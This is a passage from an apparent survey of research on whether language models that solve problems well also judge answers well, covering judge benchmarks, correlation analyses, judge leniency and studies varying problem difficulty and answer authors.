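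A more serious concern is that one oracle, GPT-4o, scores models both as solvers and as judges. A model that shares GPT-4o's preferences will write answers that GPT-4o rates highly and will also agree with its verdicts, even if those preferences have little to do with quality. The oracle's preferences affect the rankings in AlignEval, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built from their results to rank models by their skill as judges. They made one version with GPT-4o's labels and another with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Among 23 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks tenth with GPT-4o's labels and first with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. An earlier release of GPT-4o ranks second with GPT-4o's labels and ties for seventh with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

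Taste cannot be the whole explanation, because the link persists when people replace the oracle in both labelling the answer pairs and ranking the models' own answers. Liu and colleagues also tested the 23 models as judges on HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs labelled by human annotators, keeping only pairs with a clear preference. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.813 with the Chatbot Arena ranking of the models' own answers. The correlation was somewhat higher for AlignEval's two versions, at 0.856 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.885 with Claude's.

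IFEval was the best single predictor of the Arena ranking, with a correlation of 0.919, even though it doesn't test judging. It uses simple programs to check whether a model's answers obey precise instructions, such as those about format. If judging had a special connection with writing good answers, we would expect a test of judging to predict answer quality better than IFEval does. Liu and colleagues also warn that training a model as a judge could raise its AlignEval rank without improving its answers. On JudgeBench, small reward models do about as well as chat models that are much stronger, which offers some support for this warning.

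Researchers have nevertheless begun to use the link between solving and judging to predict model performance. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) proposes testing whether a base model can tell answers that satisfy a rubric from answers that violate it, as a low-compute way to estimate how good the model will be after further training.

### General capability as a rival explanation

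Solving and judging could be correlated because judging uses the ability to solve, or because general capability improves both. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden variables behind many test scores, shows how large the effect of general capability might be. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

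That result gives a rough baseline for the correlation between judging and solving. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the factor explains 75% of the variance, a typical loading is about 0.87, the square root of 0.75. Two benchmarks with this loading and nothing else in common will correlate at about 0.75 (0.87 × 0.87). A test of judging that behaves like an ordinary benchmark should therefore correlate with a test of solving at about 0.75, even if judges make no use of their ability to solve. Chen and colleagues' three correlations range from 0.71 to 0.90, and the one based on human labels is 0.81. Only the highest is clearly above 0.75, and with 11 models even that difference could be chance.

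*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the first study of this kind, which covered 29 models, found three factors rather than one, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with both of the others, at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and at 0.70 with the logarithm of the model's size. A later study by Ilić and Gignac (2024) settled on one general factor.

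The scores that Liu and colleagues published for their 23 models allow a small test of whether some abilities predict judging better than others. Besides IFEval, the scores cover MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers that resemble real user queries and draw on knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the rank correlation of each benchmark with three measures of judging.

| Test of judging | MixEval-Hard (knowledge and reasoning) | IFEval (instruction following) |
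|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, human labels | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| AlignEval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o's labels | 0.80 | 0.82 |

On HelpSteer3, knowledge and reasoning seem to matter slightly more than instruction following. But MixEval-Hard and IFEval also correlate with each other, at 0.81, so each benchmark's correlation with judging partly reflects what the other measures. A partial correlation removes this overlap by measuring how well one benchmark predicts judging among models with the same rank on the other. For HelpSteer3, it is 0.62 for MixEval-Hard and 0.43 for IFEval. With 23 models, the 95% intervals run from about 0.3 to 0.8 and from about 0 to 0.7, so the difference could easily be chance. With GPT-4o's labels, the partial correlation is higher for IFEval, at 0.48, than for MixEval-Hard, at 0.41.

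Individual models that are strong in one ability and weak in the other are more informative, but there are few. Qwen1.5 72B and Llama 3.1 8B score almost the same on MixEval-Hard (45.7 and 44.8). Llama follows instructions far better (79.6 to 61.8 on IFEval), yet Qwen is the better judge (46.1 to 36.5 on HelpSteer3). Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Flash tie on IFEval at 89.3, but the Llama model scores higher on both MixEval-Hard (66.0 to 47.4) and HelpSteer3 (73.1 to 60.2).

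Both comparisons suggest that knowledge and reasoning matter more than instruction following. A third comparison fits that view less well, because GPT-4o leads Qwen2.5 72B by almost ten points on MixEval-Hard but by less than one on HelpSteer3. Qwen1.5 72B's advantage could also come from any ability that grows with size, since it has nine times as many parameters as the Llama model it outperforms. We cannot tell from published scores which explanation is right, because the models differ in size, data and training.

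### How well one test of judging predicts another

Asking which ability makes a good judge assumes that judging is a single skill. If so, models that do well on one test of judging should do well on others. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 models on three such tests: JudgeBench, MT-Bench with human experts' preferences as the standard, and RewardBench, a large collection of preferred and rejected answers. The models ranged from Mixtral 8x22B to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and the researchers switched off built-in reasoning where a model had it.

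Recent models do much better on JudgeBench than those of 2024 did. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 96.4% of its labels, Claude Opus 4.6 with 95.6%, GPT-5.4 with 81.2%, and GPT-4o with 66.7%. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Norman and colleagues scored a single verdict per pair, so random guessing would score 50%.

In their results for the 21 models, the rank correlation is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only 0.51 between JudgeBench and MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B is fifth at matching the experts' preferences on MT-Bench and 20th at finding the correct answer on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to fifth. Some of this movement is noise, because all 21 judges have a kappa between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, so a small change in score can move a model several places. The same models' scores on JudgeBench range from 0.27 to 0.88.

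The rest probably reflects the difference between preference and correctness that Frick and colleagues found in reward models. Because of this difference, a model's ability to solve problems should matter more on a test like JudgeBench than on one like MT-Bench, and a correlation found on one kind of test may not hold on the other.

RewardBench has the opposite problem to JudgeBench, because the top seven judges now score within three points of one another. Strong models' scores vary more on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026). It uses new prompts written by people, and leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original, according to The Letter Two's *Ai2's RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025).

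Smaller studies also find that judging skill carries over unevenly between tasks. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) compared seven judges on six benchmarks and broke their accuracy down by condition, such as whether the worse answer contained a factual error, a logical error or an overstated claim. The judges' strengths varied considerably between conditions and did not transfer reliably from one benchmark to another. In *SLMJury* (2026), the small model Phi-4 came first at matching human scores for summaries but ninth at matching large models' scores for conversations. The two tests differed in both the task and the source of the reference scores, so it isn't clear which difference caused the drop.

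### Models of similar strength

People choosing a judge usually choose among several good models, and the correlations are much lower within that group. In Liu and colleagues' data, judging performance on HelpSteer3 has a rank correlation of 0.81 with the Arena ranking across all 23 models, but only 0.17 among the 11 that rank highest in the Arena. The correlation between HelpSteer3 and MixEval-Hard falls less, from 0.87 to 0.60, while the one with IFEval falls from 0.83 to 0.30.

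Solving ability may still matter among strong models, since a narrower range of ability lowers any correlation. But these figures show that much of the headline correlation comes from the contrast between strong and weak models. The weakest models can hardly judge. In *SLMJury*, the scores given by two models with about a billion parameters or fewer had almost no correlation with the reference scores. Including such models makes the overall correlation look strong, even if it is weak among the other models.

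Models of similar size may also differ too little in judging skill for a comparison to reveal much. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write two solutions to each problem and choose the better one. The models agreed with the reference choice between 50% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reference choice was the majority vote of three other models. The pairs did not have to contain one right and one wrong solution, so some may have had no clearly better solution.

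Among the strongest models, the clearest exception to the overall link between solving and judging is in *RankJudge*. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of long conversations about research papers, medicine and company finances. GPT-5.5 wrote both conversations in each pair, one sound and one with a single flaw, such as an invented answer or a forgotten instruction. Judges earned credit only if they chose the better conversation, found the turn with the flaw and named the type of flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and GPT-5.5 second. Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's leading model at the time, came 11th, behind the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that strong generation does not directly carry over to judging.

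Which model wrote the conversations explains part of this. When Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, it rose from 11th to third and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. On JudgeBench, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on pairs it had written. The likely reason is that JudgeBench uses mistakes the model made without noticing, whereas in RankJudge the model plants a flaw on purpose. A judge that shares the writing model's idea of what an evasive or disorganised reply looks like should find it easier to name the flaw. Tang and colleagues call the effect self-preference, but the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so a judge could not gain by favouring its own work.

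How long a model thinks may explain more. Opus 4.7 decides how long to think, and it used an average of 549 tokens (word fragments) per comparison, against 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The previous version, Opus 4.6, had a fixed thinking budget and was substantially more accurate. Tang and colleagues tried four revised prompts on Opus 4.7, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but none brought it up to the level of Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. They conclude that the model lacks the ability. But using more tokens was not enough to make a model a good judge, since several middling judges used 7,000 to 10,000 per comparison.

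A similar irregularity appears in *OSReward* (2026), which ranks 27 judges by how accurately they decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lead, as their general strength would suggest, and GPT-4o is near the bottom. In between, however, GPT-5.2 ranks below GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are both smaller and cheaper.

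## Question-by-question tests: does solving a problem help a model judge answers to it?

A correlation across models cannot separate solving ability from general capability. One way to address this is to test whether a single model judges answers better on questions it can solve than on those it can't. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 11 judges in *Do Before You Judge* and found only a weak link, even though the better solvers were generally the better judges.

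### Eleven judges on 21 tasks

The judges were Llama 3.1 405B and ten models from the Mistral, Gemini and Gemma families. Three weaker models (Ministral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B) wrote the answers. Fourteen of the 21 tasks are subjects from MMLU-Pro, three are sets of school math problems (GSM8K and two variants of it), and four use human preferences between chat answers. Each task has 100 questions, each answered by all three weaker models, so each judge gave 300 verdicts per task.

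Each judge first answered every question once, then marked the authors' answers one at a time as correct or incorrect. In the preference tasks, the question was which of two chat answers people had preferred, and the judge decided whether the author had picked the right one. The judge did not see its own earlier answer or any other reference. Its prompt included an instruction to work through the question step by step before comparing, so a prompt that discouraged re-solving does not explain the weak link between solving and judging.

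The first results seemed to show a strong link between solving a question and judging answers to it. Lin and colleagues scored the judges by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 0.89 on the questions it had solved and 0.33 on those it had failed, and the other ten judges also scored higher on the questions they had solved.

But a judge that accepts every answer would show such a gap too. Its F1 score is 2a/(1 + a), where a is the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers. That accuracy is higher on the questions the judge can solve, because these tend to be easier. If the answering models are right on 75% of the questions the judge solved and 20% of those it failed, a judge that accepts everything scores 0.86 on the first group and 0.33 on the second.

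Lin and colleagues therefore split the verdicts into four groups, by whether the judge had solved the question and whether the model being judged had. The judges did best when that model's answer was right, whether or not they had solved the question. They did much worse on wrong answers, even when they had solved the question. In those cases, their scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.75 on MMLU-Pro, and the best judge scored only 0.44 on the writing questions of MT-Bench.

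The cause is leniency. The table gives the share of answers each judge accepted minus the share that were correct, in percentage points.

| Judge | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MT-Bench Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 5.7 | 22.1 | 33.0 | 21.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 5.3 | 21.9 | 29.7 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.7 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 4.3 | 16.8 | 36.0 | 17.2 |
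| Mistral Small 3.1 | 5.3 | 16.9 | 30.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.0 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.0 | 16.3 | 32.7 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 7.0 | 15.7 | 27.7 | 15.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.0 | 15.6 | 27.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.7 | 11.5 | 28.3 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.0 | 11.1 | 23.0 | 11.4 |

The average weights each dataset by its number of verdicts, so MMLU-Pro gets seven eighths of the weight. A strong model could still be lenient. Llama 3.1 405B was more lenient on average than Gemma 3 4B, which has about a hundredth as many parameters.

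### Holding the author's correctness fixed

Leniency can make solving and judging look linked when they are not. A lenient judge gives more right verdicts when the author is right, and the author is right more often on questions that the judge can also solve. To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation from three yes-or-no variables for each verdict. G records whether the judge solved the question, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the author's answer was correct. With r for an ordinary correlation, the partial correlation between solving and judging is

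r(G,J given A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²)].

Suppose G correlates with A at 0.3 and J correlates with A at 0.6. Even if solving and judging are connected only through the author's correctness, G and J will correlate at 0.18 (0.3 × 0.6). The numerator subtracts this amount, leaving zero.

Testing 11 judges on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and MT-Bench Writing gives 33 such correlations, 25 of them below 0.3 and the other eight between 0.3 and 0.5. The remaining datasets gave similar results. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to generate answers.

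All 33 are positive, however, and on MMLU-Pro they rise with size among the Gemma models, from 0.13 for the 4B to 0.19 for the 12B and 0.24 for the 27B. Difficulty may explain some of what remains, since a hard question can be hard both to solve and to judge, and fixing the author's correctness only partly controls for that. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Competence, Not Accuracy* that differences in difficulty can make even a judge that never reads the answers look better than chance in pooled results.

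### How both findings can hold

The weak link within each model does not contradict the strong one across models. Here is an invented example with three models.

| Model | Questions solved | Right verdicts, solved questions | Right verdicts, other questions | Right verdicts overall | Correlation within the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% | 60% | 64% | 0.10 |
| B | 60% | 80% | 70% | 76% | 0.11 |
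| C | 80% | 90% | 80% | 88% | 0.12 |

Across the three models, the correlation between solving and judging is 1, because each 20-point increase in solving accuracy comes with a 12-point increase in judging accuracy. Within each model, the correlation is only about 0.1, because a model is 10 percentage points more likely to judge an answer correctly when it has solved the question.

Model C's verdicts are right 24 points more often than model A's. If A solved as many questions as C but got no better at judging either the questions it solved or the ones it didn't, its accuracy would rise only from 64% to 68%. The other 20 points come from C judging both kinds of question better than A does, which could be due to general capability. Someone who chose a judge by its solving score would still pick the best one, but knowing whether the judge had solved a particular question would be little help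 in deciding whether to trust its verdict there.

### How much a weak correlation proves

Lin and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.5 as the sign that solving and judging rely on the same mechanism. That threshold is high for yes-or-no variables. Suppose a model solves 60% of questions, gives the right verdict on 90% of those, and guesses at random between the two verdicts on the rest. Its judging depends heavily on its solving, yet the correlation is only 0.45.

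A correlation that looks weak can also correspond to a large difference in accuracy. If a model solves 65% of questions and gives the right verdict 75% of the time, a correlation of 0.25 means its verdicts are right on about 83% of the questions it solved and 60% of those it failed. Most of the judges had partial correlations near 0.25 on MMLU-Pro. The conversion is rough because it ignores the adjustment for the author's correctness, but it suggests a larger effect than "weak" implies, and larger than the one in the invented example above.

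Noise lowers the correlation further. Lin and colleagues recorded one answer per question, and a model that gets a question right once may get it wrong on another attempt. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of solving each question in one half of a test and a 30% chance in the other half. Suppose it judges an answer by solving the question again, and its verdict is right exactly when it solves the question correctly. The correlation between its verdicts and its earlier answers would be only 0.375, even though its judging depends entirely on solving, because the two attempts often turn out differently. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model pick its most likely next word each time, but the judging prompt differs from the solving prompt, so the two attempts can still turn out differently.

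Sample size also affects how precise these correlations are. With 100 independent observations, a measured correlation of 0.2 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.4. With 300, the interval is about 0.1 to 0.3. GSM8K and MT-Bench Writing fall between these cases because each has 300 verdicts but only 100 questions. The MMLU-Pro estimates are much more precise because they use 1,400 questions.

The mathematics tasks also have a ceiling effect, because several judges solved nearly every GSM8K problem, leaving few failures for comparison. Mistral Medium 3 solved all 100 problems in one variant. The published table lists its correlation there as 0, but the correlation is undefined because both variables must vary.

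Because of these problems, the results cannot establish that judging is a separate ability. They do show that the judges often failed to use what they knew, since they accepted many wrong answers to questions they had solved.

### Giving the judge its own answer

If a judge has the knowledge but doesn't apply it, seeing its own earlier answer might help. Lin and colleagues call this self-reference. The judge answers the question in one prompt, then receives that answer in a second prompt as the reference for evaluating the author model's answer. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average. It exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases and stayed below 0.3 in only one.

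Part of the rise in correlation comes from the test's design, because the judge now uses the same attempt that is scored as its solution. This removes the noise between attempts and ties the verdict to the recorded answer, so the higher correlation does not by itself mean better judging.

The method improved scores on wrong answers when the judge had solved the question. On MMLU-Pro, these scores rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. When the judge's own answer was wrong, its verdicts got worse because it began rejecting correct answers that differed from its own. Overall, the method improved judging on MMLU-Pro for judges that solved more than half the questions, a threshold that Lin and colleagues expect to vary between datasets.

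Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same trade-off in a small programming experiment. Judging against the model's own solution stopped faulty programs from scoring highly when that solution was correct, but caused more of them to score highly when it was wrong.

### The "generative AI paradox"

The idea that models might produce good answers without being able to judge them predates these tests. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn to produce expert-like work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and logical inference. For each dataset, the models and people wrote a response in one version of the task and chose the right response from a set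 in the other.

On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing but did worse than people at choosing, and on seven of them both models did. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

In a second test, the models wrote a text and then often made mistakes when answering questions about it. West and colleagues assumed that people would make almost no mistakes about their own writing, but did not measure this.

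The paradox is a claim about how models compare with people, not that a model scores lower at choosing than at writing. Those two scores would be hard to compare anyway, because crowd workers accepted any satisfactory response in the writing task, while the choosing task had only one right option.

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested a task closer to a judge's work. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 answered 905 trivia questions, then graded one another's answers and those of a weaker model, Vicuna-13B. GPT-3.5 solved 79% of the questions but correctly graded only 62% of the other models' answers. GPT-4 also did better at solving (88%) than grading (80%), while PaLM-2 did better at grading (70%) than solving (66%).

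Much of the shortfall came from judging the answers of Vicuna, which was wrong on more than half the questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the other models' answers about as well as they solved the questions themselves. Oh and colleagues also published separate counts of each judge's verdicts on the questions it had solved and the questions it had failed. The rates below are calculated from those counts.

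| Judge | Correct answers accepted, solved questions | Wrong answers rejected, solved questions | Correct answers accepted, failed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 32% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| PaLM-2 | 91% | 16% | 89% |

Solving a question made almost no difference to whether GPT-4 and PaLM-2 accepted a correct answer to it. PaLM-2 also accepted 84% of the wrong answers to questions it had solved. Lin and colleagues later found the same pattern in newer models, where a judge's verdict depended more on how readily it accepted answers than on its knowledge. GPT-4 was much less lenient, though its acceptance rate on questions it had failed comes from only 45 answers.

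### Generator-validator consistency

Other early research tested whether a model agrees with itself. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They call the model a generator when it answers and a validator when it checks an answer. A model that always approved would look perfectly consistent, so in some tasks they asked the model for both a right and a wrong answer, then tested whether it could tell which was which. In others, the model chose between two options in random order. Random guessing would give 50% consistency in either design.

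Across tasks that included arithmetic, trivia and rewriting text in a given style, GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time and GPT-3.5 79%. GPT-4 reached 95% on trivia but only 62% on an arithmetic puzzle that required changing one number in an equation. Li and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, on its own consistent pairs of answers and verdicts, without labels. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and it became better at both answering and checking.

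A model can be consistent without being accurate, because it can make the same mistake when it writes an answer and when it judges one. Low consistency doesn't necessarily mean the model judges badly, either. If it tries to write a wrong answer but writes a right one, the test counts its correct verdict as a failure.

A stricter version compares scores for every candidate answer, including those the model would rarely give. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, found a large gap by this standard, and training closed 31.8% of it on average. But a perfectly consistent model can also show a gap. Asked for an example of a noble gas, a model might almost always say helium and almost never oganesson, even if it would accept both. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for how common an answer is by also asking the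 model for incorrect answers. If V is the probability that the model accepts an answer, a consistent model should have roughly

log [V / (1 − V)] = log P(answer when asked for a correct one) − log P(answer when asked for an incorrect one).

Helium is a common word, so it may be fairly likely under either request, and the subtraction cancels this advantage. Training models towards the corrected relationship raised the correlation between solving and judging by up to 27 percentage points over earlier methods. Part of the apparent mismatch between the two therefore comes from how it is measured, because the probability of giving an answer depends on the other possible answers, while the probability of accepting it doesn't have to.

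By 2025 some models had become far more consistent on simple tests. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then asked them in a separate prompt whether what they had written was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of thought before answering, did so about 2% of the time.

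Their consistency did not carry over to a harder test. The models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, produced right and slightly wrong answers, and then graded those answers. The grade differed from the intended one 33% of the time for o3-mini and 25% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### What current models show

Current models can often recognise a fact that they cannot recall, as Davidson and colleagues found with basketball scores. This contradicts the claim that generating is easier than judging, at least for facts. Recognition also lasts longer than recall. When they took models that had learned invented facts and trained them further on unrelated facts, recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined slowly and levelled off.

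The gap between recall and recognition depends on how much has been written about the topic. Commercial models did well at both on share prices, which the web covers heavily. On older and more obscure events, they recognised more than they could recall, and when there was too little coverage they could do neither. Longer reasoning changed neither ability much, although it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

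For mathematical reasoning, the gap is reversed. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave nine reasoning models solutions with a correct final answer but a flawed argument. Some had a missing or circular step, some had scrambled steps, and others relied on a fact that had been removed from the question. The models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

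All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but GPT-5 marked down only 52% of the flawed solutions, and the older o1 only 25%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83%. When the final answer was also wrong, every model marked down at least 97%. In one case, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that merely asserted its answer in grand language, and claimed that the solution contained an equation that wasn't there.

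The gap between solving problems and judging solutions was much smaller for people. A group of 195 people solved 81% of problems and marked down 75% of the flawed solutions. Their problems all came from the easier of the two main sources, so the comparison is somewhat biased in their favor. They were also close to chance on solutions with a missing step. The instructions said to mark these down, but whether a missing step deserves a lower mark depends partly on how strict a grader should be.

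The models' reasoning suggests that they often solved the problem, saw that the answer matched, and accepted the solution. To test this on four open models, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that each model had accepted, added 1 to the final answer, and left the argument unchanged. Between 50% and 87% of the verdicts flipped. Accepting the original solutions would have been correct if the task were only to check the final answer. When the task is to judge the argument, being able to solve the problem can make a model a worse judge, because a matching answer leads it to overlook the flaw.

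## Experiments that vary the problem and the author of the answer

In Sun and colleagues' test, a correct final answer led judges to overlook a flawed argument. How well a model judges therefore depends partly on what it is judging. Two 2025 studies examined this by pairing many judges with many authors, meaning the models that wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the author, while Lu and colleagues varied how closely the author and the judge were related.

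### Fifteen models in both roles

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both author and judge. Their 12 benchmarks contain 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, and 901 questions that test logic or scientific reasoning in ordinary language. Every problem has an answer key, which the judges did not see.

Each model answered every problem 64 times. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its answers that were correct, and the average pass rate of all 15 models shows how easy the problem is for models in general. The judges saw eight of each author's 64 answers, four right and four wrong where the author had produced enough of both. They wrote out their reasoning before judging each answer correct or incorrect.

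### Hard problems and correct answers

When the researchers split the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, the TPR rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest in every model family and all three subject areas. The TNR showed no consistent trend. The simple re-solving model predicts roughly this pattern if judges rarely share the author's mistakes, because a judge that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct answer.

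The judges' explanations show this happening. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the question asks for the probability that the two bags end up the same. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a colour, and moving either of those two makes the bags match, so the answer is 1/3. Qwen2.5 3B got it right. GPT-4o, as the judge, agreed that there were six balls and two favourable choices, but then gave 1/5 as the correct probability and rejected the answer.

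To see how common such mistakes are, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct answers from each difficulty group. GPT-4o's own solutions went wrong more often as the problems got harder. When it rejected correct answers in the hard group, 39.1% of its explanations contained a mistaken solution. Failing to solve the problem is therefore a major cause of false rejections, though it may not be the main one, since GPT-4.1-mini found no such mistake in the other 60.9%.

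The TPR pattern held when the judge was prompted to solve the problem first, and when the judge was a much larger model, Qwen3 235B. It also held when difficulty was measured without an answer key, by how much eight answers from Qwen2.5 3B disagreed with one another.

The flat TNR is harder to interpret because the mix of models that wrote the wrong answers changes with difficulty. Strong models make few mistakes on easy problems, so most wrong answers to those problems come from weak models. Two judges that reasoned at greater length, Qwen3 8B and 32B in thinking mode, did not fit the pattern, since both their TPR and their TNR improved as problems got easier.

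On hard questions in the language-reasoning group, balanced accuracy fell below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, probably because some of these questions have only three options. A judge that always picks a wrong option and accepts only answers that match it rejects every correct answer. It also rejects only half of the wrong answers, since there are two wrong options. Its TPR is 0 and its TNR is 0.5, so its balanced accuracy is 0.25. With ten options or open-ended answers, a judge's wrong answer is less likely to match the wrong answer it is judging, and the researchers did not see scores below chance on those questions.

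One of these questions states that platypuses are mammals without teeth, and asks whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The answer key has "uncertain", presumably because the premises don't rule out a mammal being a reptile. Llama 3.1 8B gave that answer. The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, found its reasoning mostly correct but rejected the conclusion on the grounds that platypuses are clearly not reptiles. The judge's error was to rely on outside knowledge about animals when the question was only about what the premises imply.

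### Strong authors and wrong answers

The author's strength mainly affects the TNR. To compare authors fairly, Zhou and colleagues kept only problems that all 15 authors had answered wrongly at least once, and drew one wrong answer per author for each problem. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B. Nearly every judge showed the same decline, in all three subject areas. In the corresponding test on correct answers, the TPR was mostly above 0.7 and came close to 1 for the strongest authors.

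These differences are large enough to affect how useful a judge is. If Qwen2.5 72B had a TPR of 0.95 with both authors, its balanced accuracy would be about 0.82 on Llama's answers and 0.56 on Qwen3's. A single figure for a judge's skill is therefore of little use unless we know which models wrote the answers.

Weak models' wrong solutions often contradict themselves. One problem is to find the probability that two numbers, each drawn at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama 3.1 8B correctly wrote that the sum is odd when exactly one of the numbers is 2, but then counted that case as even, got a probability of 1, and concluded that an odd sum is impossible. A judge can reject this answer by spotting the contradiction, without knowing that the right answer is 13/18. When strong models are wrong, they tend to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason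 consistently from it.

A larger check supports this explanation. GPT-4.1-mini searched 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing final answers, and it found fewer of these faults in the answers from stronger models.

This also suggests that the judges did not rely only on re-solving the problem. A judge that compares the final answer with its own should reject a well-written wrong answer as readily as a clumsy one, unless it made the same mistake. Shared mistakes probably explain some of the decline in TNR, since the test used only problems that every model sometimes gets wrong.

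Faulty answer keys may also contribute. If a key is wrong, all 15 authors will appear to have made mistakes, so the problem is likely to pass the filter. A strong author's correct answer then counts as wrong, and so does the judge's decision to accept it. The researchers used several automatic checkers and two language models to catch correct answers in an unusual format, but these checks don't fix a wrong key. A great many keys would have to be wrong to explain the fall from 68% to 17%.

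### How much the judge's own ability adds

Averaged over all problems, better solvers were better judges, as in the earlier comparisons across models. The relationship looks different when Zhou and colleagues separate the problems by difficulty:

| Average pass rate | How balanced accuracy changes as the judge's solving improves |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 (hard) | Levels off at about 0.65 in mathematics and stays flat in the other areas |
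| 0.4 to 0.5 (medium) | Rises in a nearly straight line, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 (easy) | Rises steadily until the judge solves about 90%, then much faster |

A model that solves many more problems than another can be little or no better at judging answers. On hard mathematics problems, Qwen3 32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5 72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 0.7 as judges. On medium problems, Qwen3 32B solved about 80% and had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.7 for a model that solved about 50%.

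If judges worked only by re-solving problems, balanced accuracy should rise by at least half as much as the share of problems solved, under both the strict and lenient versions of the re-solving model discussed earlier. A 30-point increase in the share solved should therefore add at least 15 points of balanced accuracy, but here it added about five. A correlation above 0.9 means that the better solver is reliably the better judge, but it does not measure how much judging improves.

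The difference between solving and judging is clearest on the easiest problems. On problems with an average pass rate above 0.9, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 0.1. Something other than solving ability must explain the gap, and Zhou and colleagues suggest it is the ability to notice subtle mistakes in someone else's reasoning. They recommend testing strong candidates directly as judges, since their solving scores are too similar to distinguish them.

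### Which authors benefit from a judge

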